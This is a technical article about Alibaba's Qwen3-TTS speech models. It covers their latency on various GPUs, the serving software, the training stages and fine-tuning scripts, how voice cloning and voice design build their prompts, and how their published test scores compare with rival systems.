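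The 12Hz models are slower than the 25Hz models when handling a single request, because they generate 15 extra codes per step. The published real-time factor (RTF) of the 1.7B model is 0.313 at 12Hz and 0.253 at 25Hz. With six concurrent requests, the 12Hz model is faster, at 0.463 versus 0.725, because the heavy 25Hz decoder slows down much more under load than the light 12Hz one.

### Speeds on named hardware

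Marafioti measured the 1.7B model on four Nvidia machines, with and without CUDA graphs. *Faster Qwen3-TTS* lists speeds as seconds of audio per second of computing, the inverse of the usual RTF, so the table converts them to RTF.

| Machine | RTF, ordinary code | RTF, CUDA graphs | First audio, ordinary code | First audio, CUDA graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 5.46 | 0.92 | 3,573 ms | 693 ms |
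| DGX Spark (desktop computer) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 661 ms | 400 ms |
| RTX 4090 | 1.22 | 0.24 | 850 ms | 174 ms |
| H100 (data-centre GPU) | 2.28 | 0.30 | 1,525 ms | 241 ms |

Without CUDA graphs, neither the RTX 4090, a gaming card, nor the far more expensive H100 generated speech in real time. The RTX 4090 was faster than the H100 in both versions. Marafioti attributes this to the RTX 4090's higher clock speed, since the H100 is designed to process many requests together.

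These results make Alibaba's latency claim plausible. Marafioti's first piece of audio contained eight steps, twice as many as Alibaba's. On the RTX 4090, each step took about 19 ms including decoding, so four fewer steps would cut the wait from 174 ms to roughly 100 ms, close to the 101 ms Alibaba reports for the same model.

Sending smaller pieces shortens the wait further, but each piece adds decoding work. On the Jetson, the 0.6B model produced its first audio after 240 ms with one step per piece, but its RTF was 1.33, too slow for continuous playback. With two steps per piece, the wait rose to 266 ms and the RTF fell to 0.96, just fast enough. With eight, the wait was 556 ms and the RTF was 0.72.

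Server software can avoid most of this overhead by making only the first piece small. *Speech Generation on vLLM-Omni*, a design document from the vLLM-Omni project, describes a first piece of two steps when the server is quiet and up to 16 when it is busy. Later pieces have 25 steps, or two seconds of audio. On an H200, a newer data-centre GPU, the 1.7B CustomVoice model produced its first audio in 64 ms this way, compared with 733 ms when the server finished the whole recording first. The RTF rose from 0.124 to 0.160, so streaming needlessly slows down audiobooks and other work where nobody is waiting.

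In August 2026, the company Nari Labs published its own open-source server for the model, and a member of its team gave the results on the forum Hacker News (toebee, in *How we made a text-to-speech model respond in sub-50 ms*). The table puts them beside the other reported latencies:

| Reported by | Hardware | Load | First audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxServe | H100 | 1 request | 40 ms |
| *Speech Generation on vLLM-Omni* | H200 | 1 request | 64 ms |
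| *Speech Generation on vLLM-Omni* | H200 | 10 at once | 425 ms |
| vLLM | Two H20s | 1 request | 71 ms |
| vLLM | Two H20s | 64 at once | 1,128 ms |
| toebee | H100 | 10 new requests per second | 34 ms |
| toebee | RTX 4090 | About 10 at once | 50 ms |

Developers reported all of these figures for their own software, and their tests differ in voice, text and the size of the first piece. The 34 ms on the H100 is a 95th percentile, so 95% of requests were at least that fast, while the vLLM-Omni figures are averages. Still, three separate projects started faster than the 97 ms Alibaba advertises, so that figure is not the model's minimum delay.

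A user who tried Nari Labs' server on a rented machine waited 12.7 seconds for the first byte of audio for a long poem. The 7.7 MB download held about 160 seconds of uncompressed audio. The server had probably generated the whole recording before sending any of it. A program that calls the server has to request streaming to benefit from its low latency.

A fast start also doesn't guarantee smooth playback. With 64 requests at once, the two H20s produced 42.9 seconds of audio per second, after improvements that had raised the rate by 61.5%. Each request averaged only 0.67 seconds of audio per second, including the wait before the first packet, so listeners would probably hear gaps. VoxServe also tracks the share of audio pieces that arrive in time to prevent gaps, which is a better measure for a busy service.

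### What the available software can do

On the day of the release, people outside Alibaba could not get the advertised real-time speech from the open models. Qwen recommended vLLM-Omni for efficient use, but at the time it supported only offline generation, in which a program processes a batch of texts and saves the recordings. Qwen's Python package returned only complete recordings, and the official repository had no streaming when Marafioti wrote the documentation for *Faster Qwen3-TTS*. Alibaba's paid cloud service offered real-time access.

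Outside developers filled the gap within weeks. In February 2026, VoxServe released a server that accepts text in pieces and streams audio. By then vLLM-Omni could answer requests over a network, but it sent audio only after generating the whole recording. It has since added streaming.

In November 2026, vLLM-Omni still did not fully use the dual-track design. A program can send it text bit by bit, but by default the server waits for the complete text before generating speech, according to vLLM's *Speech API*. Another mode starts earlier, after a full stop, question mark or similar break. This mode works only for Chinese and English, and it handles each segment as a new request without any information about how the previous one sounded, so the intonation can jump between sentences.

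Developers who want speech to begin before a full sentence has arrived need software that feeds text to the model token by token. VoxServe's server does this, and toebee describes the same feature in Nari Labs' version. Qwen's claim that audio can start "after a single character is input" is therefore realistic for the model, but not for every program that runs it.

The 1.7B model can run on a single Nvidia GPU, according to vLLM's server setup guide, *Qwen/Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-1.7B-CustomVoice*. Each server process loads only one model, so a service that offers preset voices, cloning and voice design needs three processes or has to restart when it switches models.

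The smaller model can generate speech in real time without a GPU. OCDevel (2026) compared six programs that run Qwen3-TTS on ordinary processors, using compressed versions of the weights. In the program it ranked first, the 0.6B model ran faster than real time with 8-bit weights, while the 1.7B model had an RTF of about 1.8 to 2.4. At that speed, a half-hour podcast takes roughly an hour to generate. According to OCDevel, doing this on rented Amazon servers costs $5 to $7 a month.

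## How were the models trained, and how can users adapt them?

Alibaba trained Qwen3-TTS in six stages. The first three, called pre-training, used a very large collection of recordings to teach the model to speak. The last three, called post-training, improved its output and gave it particular voices. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* covers all six in less than a page, stating the purpose of each stage but omitting most of the details.

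### Five million hours of speech

In pre-training, the model receives the text of a recording and learns to predict its audio codes. The first stage used more than five million hours of speech, or over 225 billion steps at 12.5 steps per second. Alibaba wanted the model to learn a "monotonic mapping" from text to speech, meaning that it works through the text in order without skipping or going back.

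A collection of this size is bound to include noisy audio and faulty transcripts. If a transcript leaves out words the speaker said, the model can learn to add words that are not in the text. Alibaba blames noisy data for such hallucinations. In the second stage, it sorted the recordings by quality and continued training on the better ones. It does not say how it judged quality or how many hours of audio remained.

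The third stage prepared the model for long passages. Alibaba raised the maximum length of a training example from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens and included long recordings more often. If each step takes up one token position, as the dual-track design implies, the limit rose from about 11 to 44 minutes of speech for the 12Hz models and from about 5.5 to 22 minutes for the 25Hz models. Without this stage, the 25Hz models could not have produced in one pass the ten-minute recordings Alibaba advertises.

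### Learning from listeners' choices

A model that predicts recordings well may still speak in ways that people dislike. Alibaba therefore used human feedback to build preference pairs, each with two recordings made from the same prompt, one of which people preferred. For example, both might read "the train leaves at nine from platform two" in the same voice, but one pauses in the wrong place.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred recording more probable relative to the rejected one. Earlier methods first trained a separate network to predict human ratings and then tuned the model to score well with that network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the extra network and minimise this loss instead:

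*L* = −log *σ*( *β* log( π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*₊ | *x*) ) − *β* log( π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*₋ | *x*) ) )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₊ is the preferred recording and *y*₋ is the rejected one, both represented as codes. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a recording, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how close the model has to stay to the frozen copy.

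At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred recording and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to −log 0.8 = 0.22 when *β* = 1. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change the weights most.

DPO can only teach differences present in its preference pairs. Lane (2026), in *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)*, adapted Qwen3-TTS to Irish and then tried to give it an Ulster accent with DPO, but the accent did not change. Only 25 of the 1,000 recordings available for the pairs leaned towards Ulster pronunciation, and the preferred recordings differed from the rejected ones mainly in clarity. The effect of Alibaba's own DPO training therefore depends heavily on what its listeners were judging, but Alibaba does not describe their instructions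 or give the number of pairs.

### Rewards from rules

In the second post-training stage, Alibaba used rule-based rewards, which a program can calculate faster than people can judge recordings. Alibaba does not say which rules it used, but a simple one would be to transcribe each recording and score it as 1 minus its word error rate.

It trained the model on these rewards with GSPO, a method that Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), also at Qwen, introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. The model generates a group of outputs for one prompt, and the training program compares each output's reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group:

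*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four recordings receive 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, the mean is 0.9 and the values of *A* are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training makes the first two recordings more likely and the last one less likely.

The program makes several updates from each batch of recordings, so after the first update the recordings come from a slightly outdated version of the model. The sequence-level importance ratio measures how far the model has moved since then:

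*s*ᵢ = ( π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) / π_old(*y*ᵢ | *x*) )^(1/|*y*ᵢ|)

π_old is the version that generated the recordings, and |*y*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The exponent turns the total change into an average per token. If each of 125 codes becomes 1% more probable, the whole sequence becomes about 3.5 times as probable, but *s* is only 1.01. Training then maximises the group's average of

min( *s*ᵢ *A*ᵢ, clip(*s*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ᵢ )

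where "clip" keeps *s* within a narrow range. Once *s* for a good recording passes the upper limit, making the recording even more probable earns nothing more. This prevents the model from changing too much on the basis of old samples. Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004 in their own experiments.

GRPO, the method that GSPO replaced at Qwen, calculates a separate ratio for every token, although the reward applies to the whole output. Zheng and colleagues argue that these ratios add noise that builds up over long outputs and can ruin the model permanently. The argument seems to suit speech, where ten seconds take 125 steps and a single score covers all of them. However, their evidence comes from a 30-billion-parameter text model trained on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

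Alibaba's test results are harder to interpret because it did not publish its reward rules. If it rewarded a low word error rate, it trained the model on the same measure it later used to compare the model with rivals. Alibaba claims that the 1.7B model achieves human-like quality "without overfitting to ASR-related metrics" (ASR is automatic speech recognition), but it published no experiment testing this claim. The paper on Alibaba's newer model, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, does list four rewards for its language model: correct content, a plausible length, variety between outputs, and natural pacing and pauses.

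### Preset voices

In the last stage, Alibaba fine-tuned the model on recordings of particular speakers so that it can use their voices without a reference clip. This produced the CustomVoice models. Alibaba used recordings in only one language for the Aiden voice, but the finished model can speak all ten of its languages in that voice.

The Base models that users can adapt have probably also been through the first two post-training stages. Alibaba attributes the 1.7B Base model's best English result to post-training, so "Base" does not seem to mean "only pre-trained".

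### What Alibaba left out

Alibaba does not say where it got the five million hours of training audio. That much would be very hard to record in studios, so most of it probably came from existing media, and the speakers may not know about the project.

Alibaba also gives no breakdown of the training data by language. Even the number of languages is unclear, since the abstract mentions 10 and the introduction "more than 10". *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026), which describes another multilingual system, reports that Chinese and English each made up about 30% of the fine-tuning data, and no other language more than 3%. Qwen's data may be similarly uneven, which would matter to anyone using the model for Portuguese or Korean.

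The Qwen3-TTS report also doesn't include scores after each stage or an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one stage to measure what it contributes. The developers of the other system did publish scores after each stage. Across nine languages, its average error rate fell from 5.41% to 5.01% after they rewarded accuracy and speaker similarity, and to 4.86% after a further stage that rewarded realism. Those gains are useful but modest. Alibaba's post-training may have achieved more or less than this, and readers can't tell how much of the model's quality comes from DPO, GSPO or the amount of data.

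### Fine-tuning on one speaker

Users can carry out their own version of the last stage with scripts that Qwen published. The Hugging Face user vadimbelsky reproduces Qwen's instructions in *Fine Tuning Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-1.7B/0.6B-Base*. They come down to four steps:

1. Split the recordings into short clips and list each one in a file with its transcript and a reference clip of the speaker. Qwen strongly recommends using the same reference clip throughout.
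2. Run `prepare_data.py`, which converts the recordings into audio codes.
3. Run `sft_12hz.py` on a Base model and choose a name for the voice. The script saves a copy of the model after each epoch, or pass through the data.
4. Generate some test sentences with the saved copies and keep the best one.

The script trains both of the networks that predict codes, with this loss:

*L* = *L*(first code) + 0.3 × *L*(other 15 codes)

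Each term is a cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the correct codes a higher probability. The finished model works like a CustomVoice model with one preset voice. The scripts support only one speaker per model, so a company that wants five voices has to train and store five models. Qwen says it will add support for several speakers later.

Qwen does not state a minimum amount of audio for fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Qwen3-TTS for high-quality voice cloning*, by the AI hosting company Baseten, describes training on 800 clips of one English speaker, about an hour and a half in total. Training took about an hour on one H100. Automatic scores for similarity and quality were not materially better than those for cloning without training. Baseten sells training services, so it had no reason to play down the benefit. It found that some sentences sounded more expressive after training,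 and the first audio arrived after about 130 ms, compared with 154 ms for cloning from a clip and its transcript. For a single voice with little data, it makes sense to try cloning first.

Baseten also improved the speaker embedding, the description of the voice that the model receives, by averaging the embeddings of 64 clips. It did this because embeddings of single clips from the same person typically had a similarity of only about 0.7 to each other, compared with at least 0.85 to their average.

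The learning rate sets how much each update changes the weights. Qwen's guide uses 0.000002 in its main example but 0.00002, ten times as much, in the ready-made script at the end. Baseten found that rates above 0.00001 tend to harm the voice when there is little data, and Lane also lowered the rate to 0.00001. Users who copy the ready-made script should therefore lower its learning rate.

### Two faults in the training script

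When Lane first ran Qwen's script on Irish recordings, the reported loss fell as it should, but the finished models of both sizes produced Irish-sounding babble and did not stop. Lane traced this to two faults.

The first problem made the model learn to predict the code two steps ahead instead of the next one. A training program shifts the list of correct answers by one place so that the model learns to predict the next code at each step. Qwen's script did this, and then the software library it uses did it again.

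The second fault affected the small module that fills in the other 15 codes. During training, its input already contained the codes it was supposed to predict. With those codes in its input, it got 32% to 53% of them right, depending on the codebook. Under the conditions of real speech generation, it got only 1% to 6% right, compared with 5% to 17% for the untouched Base model. Training had made the module worse, even though the loss suggested progress.

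Lane examined one version of the script, so users should check whether theirs still has these faults. The damage may be less obvious in short runs on a language the model already speaks. A falling loss is not enough evidence that fine-tuning has worked, so users need to listen to newly generated speech.

### New languages

Fine-tuning can also add languages outside the official ten. For Emirati Arabic, vadimbelsky added a new language code to the 1.7B model and set the code's starting values to the average of those for the existing languages. The fine-tuned model is available with audio samples, but vadimbelsky does not report error rates or the amount of speech used in training.

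Lane's Irish work has much better evidence. It used 12.8 hours of recordings by 202 volunteers from Common Voice, and the corrected script. The table shows the share of characters that a speech recogniser got wrong, first on sentences from Common Voice and then on sentences from the separate Fleurs collection:

| Speech | Common Voice | Fleurs |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| Smaller system trained from scratch | 21.6% | 39.7% |
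| Qwen 1.7B, cloning without training | 31.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 0.6B, fine-tuned | 10.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 0.6B, after a second round | 6.7% | 15.9% |

Fine-tuning roughly halved the error on Fleurs compared with cloning, even though Lane fine-tuned the smaller model. Less data can be enough if it is clean. Lane reached a 22.6% error on Fleurs with 106 minutes of selected speech from three people, by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

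Lane got around the single-speaker limit by labelling all 202 volunteers as one speaker. This produced a new voice that, in an automatic test, was not unusually close to any volunteer's. Mixing only three speakers worked less well because the voice ended up too similar to one of theirs.

For the second round, the model generated 1,000 recordings, and a pronunciation checker built from dictionary entries selected 84 of them for further training. Lane also tried selecting 84 with a speech recogniser. In single runs, that gave a lower error on Fleurs, 13.3% compared with 15.3% for the dictionary method, but the two methods did not differ significantly when scored with an independent recogniser. Selecting this way risks improving a model's score on one recogniser without improving its speech, and Alibaba's undisclosed rewards raise the same risk.

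The Irish voice also reflects the accents in its training data. By Lane's automatic count, 8,451 of the 12,311 training clips lean towards the Munster dialect and only 229 towards Ulster. Further training on the Ulster clips made the voice worse without changing its accent. Lane has not yet tested the voice with native Irish speakers, so it is unclear how natural it sounds to them.

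## How does it clone a voice or make one from a description?

Cloning and voice design both put information about the voice into the prompt, the input that the backbone processes before it predicts the first audio code. Neither changes the model's weights, as fine-tuning it on a new voice would, so a user can switch voices with every request.

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* covers cloning, voice design and style control in two short paragraphs. vLLM-Omni's code gives much more detail, because its developers copied the prompt layout from Qwen's own software.

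### From a recording to one vector

Both cloning modes start with a speaker embedding. For a four-second reference clip, the program converts the audio to 24 kHz and computes a mel-spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and 375 columns, one for every 256 audio samples. The speaker encoder network then reduces these 48,000 numbers to the embedding, a single vector that has 2,048 numbers in the 1.7B model.

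An outside developer has published the encoder separately as *ECAPA-TDNN Voice Encoder (from Qwen3-TTS 1.7B)*. ECAPA-TDNN is a common design for recognising speakers. It computes a list of features *h*ₜ for each moment *t* of the clip and then summarises them by attentive statistics pooling. In the standard version, the network gives each moment a weight *α*ₜ, with all weights adding up to 1, and calculates an average and a spread for every feature:

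*μ* = Σ *α*ₜ *h*ₜ

*σ* = √( Σ *α*ₜ (*h*ₜ − *μ*)² )

A final layer turns *μ* and *σ* into the embedding. Both sums run over the whole clip, so the embedding doesn't record when anything happened. For example, it can record that someone's pitch varies a lot, but not that it rose on the fourth word.

### Cloning from the vector alone

Embedding-only cloning, which Qwen's software calls X-Vector mode, gives the generator no information about the voice except this vector. The prompt and the generation steps that follow it both have a text side and an audio side. At each position, the program adds together one vector from each side.

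Here is the prompt for "the train leaves at nine from platform two", again with one token per word:

| Position | Text side | Audio side |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Opening of the model's turn | Nothing |
| 4 | Placeholder | "Think" marker |
| 5 | Placeholder | Opening marker |
| 6 | Placeholder | Language tag (English) |
| 7 | Placeholder | Closing marker |
| 8 | Placeholder | **Speaker embedding** |
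| 9 | Start of text | Placeholder |
| 10 | the | Start of audio |

The embedding is the same length as the backbone's other input vectors, so it fits into position 8 without conversion. After position 10, the backbone predicts the first audio code, and the remaining words go in one per step. Qwen's software feeds in text this way by default for cloning, but for preset and designed voices it loads the whole text first unless the user changes the setting.

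The model has to create the rhythm and intonation from the text and whatever general tendencies the embedding contains. Qwen warns that cloning quality "may be reduced" in this mode.

### Cloning by continuation

In-context cloning, or ICL mode, adds the clip itself and its transcript. The program encodes the clip with the 12Hz tokenizer, which turns four seconds of audio into 50 steps of 16 codes each. It looks up a vector for each code and sums the 16 vectors in each step. The 50 summed vectors go into the prompt where the model's own earlier output would normally be.

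Suppose the speaker says "we waited an hour for the bus home" in the clip. The first nine positions are the same as before, including the speaker embedding, and the rest of the prompt looks like this:

| Position | Text side | Audio side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | we | Start of audio |
| 11 | waited | Clip, 0–80 ms |
| 17 | home | Clip, 480–560 ms |
| 18 | the | Clip, 560–640 ms |
| 25 | two | Clip, 1,120–1,200 ms |
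| 26 | End of text | Clip, 1,200–1,280 ms |
| 27–60 | Placeholder | Clip, 1,280–4,000 ms |

To the model, it looks as if it has been reading one long text aloud and has just finished "home". It carries on with "the train leaves" in the same manner. The difference between the two modes is easiest to see in what the new codes *c* depend on. With *v* as the speaker embedding and *x* as the new text, embedding-only cloning samples from

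*P*(*c* | *v*, *x*)

and in-context cloning from

*P*(*c* | *v*, *x*_clip, *r*, *x*)

where *x*_clip is the transcript and *r* is the sequence of codes from the clip. Unlike *v*, the sequence *r* keeps the order and timing of the sounds, so the model can pick up the speaker's pauses, pace and intonation. Alibaba gives this as the advantage of in-context cloning, which in its words "better preserves prosody".

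The model uses the transcript to work out how much of the text the speaker has already said. Without it, the model would have four seconds of speech with no matching text. An error in the transcript would give the model the wrong position in the text, so the repository's guide, *Voice Cloning*, asks users to check that the transcript matches the recording exactly.

The table also shows that in-context cloning reduces the benefit of feeding text gradually. The clip takes up more positions than the two sentences have words, so the prompt already contains all the new text. Text is added during generation only if it extends past the end of the clip.

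The two modes compare as follows for this clip and sentence:

| | Embedding-only | In-context |
|---|---|---|
| User provides | Clip | Clip and exact transcript |
| Generator receives | Embedding | Embedding, audio codes and transcript |
| Prompt length | 10 positions | 60 positions |
| Main loss | The speaker's rhythm and intonation | Some speed and convenience |

In-context cloning is the default in Qwen's package, and *Voice Cloning* recommends embedding-only cloning only when no transcript is available. vLLM's server uses embedding-only cloning for any voice uploaded without a transcript. The prompt code also switches to this mode if an in-context request has no transcript, and it only logs a warning. A developer who forgets the transcript may therefore get a worse clone without noticing why.

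The advertised three seconds is a recommendation. vLLM-Omni rejects only clips with fewer than 1,024 audio samples, about 0.04 seconds at 24 kHz. *Voice Cloning* suggests using five to ten seconds if the result is poor. It also recommends a clean recording of one person speaking normally, without shouting or whispering.

### Saving a clone for later

Qwen's package can analyse a clip once and store the results, so a program can reuse them to read many sentences in the same voice. The stored object, which *Voice Clone Prompt* documents, contains the speaker embedding, the clip's audio codes, the transcript and two switches for the mode. In embedding-only mode, the field for the audio codes stays empty.

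The embedding alone takes up 4,096 bytes (2,048 numbers at 16 bits each), less than a typical email. Someone who has the embedding can use the voice without the original recording.

### Voices from a description

The VoiceDesign model doesn't need a recording. The user enters the text to be spoken and a description of the voice, such as "Male, 17 years old, tenor range, gaining confidence" (from one of Qwen's examples).

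The program arranges these in ChatML, a format that Alibaba's chatbots also use. ChatML marks where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. The description becomes the user's turn. The model's turn starts with the text to be spoken, and the model then generates the audio as its response. Because the description comes first, every later prediction can depend on it.

The prompt has no position for a speaker embedding, so the model has to work out from the words alone what a confident 17-year-old tenor sounds like. Alibaba says it can interpret such descriptions because it is built on the Qwen3 text models. This is plausible, since a text model has already learned how words like "husky" and "nervous" relate to other words. But it still has to learn how a husky or nervous voice sounds from recordings with matching descriptions.

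A description can cover the voice, the delivery or both. Another of Qwen's example descriptions specifies an incredulous tone with a hint of panic but no age or sex, so the model has to choose the speaker. Even a detailed description fits many people, and the model picks its codes partly at random, so two runs with the same description can produce different speakers.

Alibaba Cloud accounts for this uncertainty in the instructions for its paid voice-design service. Customers generate a voice, listen to a preview and try again if they don't like it. They then use the voice they chose for later requests.

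### The undisclosed "thinking pattern"

Alibaba also trained the model with a "probabilistically activated *thinking pattern*" to help it follow instructions, "especially for complex descriptions". "Probabilistically activated" presumably means that the pattern appeared in a random share of the training examples, which would let the model work with or without it.

Alibaba discloses little more than this and does not say what the pattern contained or how often it was active. The name suggests something like the thinking mode of the Qwen3 text models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A speech model could similarly turn a long description into a plan, such as "low pitch, slow, slight tremor", before speaking.

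In the prompt, the "think" marker at position 4 opens a section that contains only the language tag and closes at position 7. If the user leaves the language on automatic, the program uses a "no think" marker and an empty section. In both cases the section closes before the first audio code, so the model can't write a plan there. This suggests that the thinking pattern either helped only during training or was much simpler than its name implies, but the layout doesn't settle which.

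In the paper's conclusion, Alibaba links the pattern to the model's record scores in voice design. It published no comparison with a model trained without the pattern, so it's unclear how much the pattern helped. Alibaba also doesn't explain where the descriptions in the training data came from. Writing them by hand for a large share of five million hours of audio would be impractical, so software probably generated most of them. If so, the model may be weaker on vocal qualities that the software couldn't detect or label.

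### Style instructions for preset voices

The 1.7B CustomVoice model combines a fixed voice with a written instruction such as "very happy". The instruction goes in a user turn before the text, as a voice description does.

The preset voice occupies position 8, where a clone has its speaker embedding. CustomVoice has no speaker encoder and instead takes the vector from the table where the backbone also looks up audio codes. The codes of the first codebook take up 2,048 entries, and the voices have higher numbers, such as 2,861 for Aiden and 2,878 for Dylan. Alibaba presumably set the voice entries' values during speaker fine-tuning.

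The language tag can also affect a preset voice. If the user chooses a dialect voice and leaves the language on automatic, vLLM-Omni inserts a tag for that dialect. Its developers say this makes the generation of audio codes more stable.

### Keeping a designed voice constant

A designed voice is hard to reuse directly, because the VoiceDesign model has only the description to go on each time. A game character might sound like a different teenager in every scene. Qwen documents a way around this that uses two models:

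1. VoiceDesign reads a short text in the desired voice.
2. The user gives this recording and its text to a Base model, which stores them as a reusable clone.
3. The Base model speaks all further lines.

A clip made with VoiceDesign suits in-context cloning well. The user already has the transcript, since it is the text given to VoiceDesign, and the recording has no background noise unless the model adds some. The user should still listen to the clip once, because a misread word would make the transcript wrong.

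Once cloned, the character can no longer take instructions. *Generation Methods*, another page of the repository's documentation, lists a separate function for each type of model. The function for preset voices takes an optional instruction and the one for voice design takes a description, but Qwen documents no way to give instructions to a cloned voice.

The cause is probably the training rather than the prompt format, because vLLM-Omni's code would put an instruction in front of a cloning request just as it does for the other models. Alibaba describes better control over speech as one result of its last training stage, the speaker fine-tuning that produced CustomVoice, and the Base models did not go through that stage.

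Users can still influence a clone indirectly. In-context cloning copies how the clip is spoken, so someone who needs a calm and an excited version of a character can design and store two clips. The wording of the new lines also affects how they are spoken. In Qwen's example, the nervous teenager's lines contain false starts and ellipses, which make the speech hesitant without any instruction.

### Giving instructions to a clone

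In October 2026, Ronacher tried to get around the limit while building a computer game with his children. The game needed a narrator who didn't sound like a standard AI voice.

He noticed that Base and CustomVoice both represent the speaker with one vector at the same place in the prompt. He also found that their transformer weights are nearly identical. So he computed an embedding of his own voice with Base and gave it to CustomVoice in place of a preset voice, together with an instruction. Qwen's documented functions don't allow this, but the function underneath them accepts a stored clone for either model.

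Ronacher used the same method to speak new text in artificial voices, so CustomVoice can evidently produce speech from vectors that were never in its table. The method works only with the embedding. He left the field for the clip's audio codes empty, so the clone loses the speaker's rhythm and intonation, as any embedding-only clone does. That may be acceptable here, since the instruction is meant to change the delivery. The voice may also shift slightly, because the two models' weights are similar but not identical.

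Other developers have moved voices between the models too. In *Extending Qwen3-TTS*, Mastrapasqua describes a C program that saves a voice from a 30-second clip and lets users apply style instructions to it on the 1.7B model. *Qwen3-TTS preset voice embeddings* does the reverse, packaging the vectors of the nine preset voices in a file of about 37 kB for use with the Base model. A server that has loaded only Base can then offer both clones and preset voices, though without style instructions.

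### Blending two voices

An embedding is a list of numbers, so a program can calculate with it. Ronacher mixed his own voice with one he had made with VoiceDesign, a calm man in his forties. For embeddings *a* and *b* and a mixing share *t* between 0 and 1, he first took the weighted average:

*m* = (1 − *t*) *a* + *t* *b*

He then adjusted its length:

blend = (*m* / |*m*|) × ( (1 − *t*) |*a*| + *t* |*b*| )

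The second step is necessary because the average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than they are. For example, *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, −3) both have length 5, but their midpoint, (3.5, 0.5), has length 3.54. Ronacher's formula stretches it to (4.95, 0.71), which has length 5 again. Without this correction, the model would receive the shorter vector, and its response would be hard to predict.

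Ronacher used 28 seconds from a conference talk as the sample of his own voice. He had the designed voice read the same words, then generated one sentence in eleven mixtures of the two voices. As the designed voice's share increased, the result stopped sounding like him quite quickly, although some features of his voice remained. Blending is therefore better for inventing a voice than for making small changes to an existing one.

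The recordings also affected the blend. Ronacher's lapel microphone made his voice sound hollow, unlike the designed voice, and he got better results when the two recordings had similar spectrograms.

To keep a blend he liked, he had the model read the transcript in the new voice and saved the recording as a reference clip. The recording's embedding didn't exactly match the blend, so the voice changed a little, but the single audio file works like any other clip, including for in-context cloning.

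### Why the embeddings are poor at recognising people

In Ronacher's podcast test, described earlier, Qwen's embeddings matched his voice only to a clip from the same episode, while the separate ECAPA network also matched it to his conference recording.

Both networks use the ECAPA design, so the difference probably comes from their training. Developers train a speaker-verification network to give the same person similar embeddings in different recordings, which teaches it to ignore the microphone and the room. Alibaba trained its encoder together with the speech generator, to help the generator reproduce recordings. If the reference clip and the target speech came from the same recording, as is common in this kind of training, those details would have helped the generator match the target.

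For recognition, these embeddings are therefore useful mainly for telling speakers apart within one recording, such as the two hosts of a podcast. A cloned voice is likely to reproduce some of the recording conditions of the original clip, so it is worth recording a new clip with a good microphone in a quiet room, even if a worse recording of the same person already exists.

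## Do Alibaba's own test results support its claims?

Alibaba claims that Qwen3-TTS achieves state-of-the-art results in voice cloning and voice design, and that it can generate more than ten minutes of fluent speech in one pass. Its scores mostly support the cloning claims, though often by small margins. The evidence on long passages and style instructions is weaker, and some of the best scores in those areas belong to the 25Hz models, which Alibaba never released. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* covers six tests of generated speech, all scored by software.

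### Short sentences in a cloned voice

Most developers of voice-cloning systems report results on the Seed-TTS test, which the Chinese company ByteDance published with a speech model of the same name. The test contains about 2,000 Chinese and 1,000 English samples from Common Voice. For each sample, the system clones the speaker's voice from a clip and reads a new sentence. A speech recogniser, Paraformer for Chinese and Whisper for English, then transcribes the generated speech.

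The table shows the error rates in percent, counted in characters for Chinese. MiniMax is a Chinese AI company, and CosyVoice 3 comes from another team at Alibaba. The figures for real recordings are from that team's paper, *CosyVoice 3* (2025).

| Speech | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 12Hz 1.7B | 0.77 | **1.24** |
| Qwen 12Hz 0.6B | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Qwen 25Hz 1.7B (unreleased) | 1.10 | 1.49 |
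| Qwen 25Hz 0.6B (unreleased) | 1.18 | 1.64 |
| CosyVoice 3 | **0.71** | 1.45 |
| MiniMax-Speech | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| Seed-TTS | 1.12 | 2.25 |
| Real recordings | 1.26 | 2.14 |

The larger released model has the lowest English error rate of the 14 systems Alibaba lists, but CosyVoice 3 is slightly better in Chinese. Alibaba's introduction nevertheless claims the lowest word error rate on the whole benchmark. Alibaba Cloud's announcement claims only that Qwen3-TTS beats MiniMax and Seed-TTS, which is true in both languages.

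The English lead over CosyVoice 3 is only about two words in a thousand, and the Chinese deficit is only six characters in ten thousand. A second run would give slightly different numbers, but Alibaba reports no repeated runs or margins of error.

Qwen3-TTS and several rivals also score better than the real recordings, probably because a recogniser finds clean synthetic speech easier to transcribe than Common Voice clips, which volunteers record at home with ordinary microphones. In English, error rates below about 2% are a poor measure of how close a system is to human speech. The CosyVoice team found that the scores left "little room for improvements" and built a harder test.

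Alibaba left out two parts of the Seed-TTS test. The first is a set of about 400 difficult Chinese texts with repeated phrases and tongue twisters, which *CosyVoice 2* (2024) describes. The version of CosyVoice 3 that got 0.71% on ordinary Chinese sentences got 5.66% on these. Alibaba doesn't report a result on this set for Qwen3-TTS, so its table doesn't show how well the model handles difficult text.

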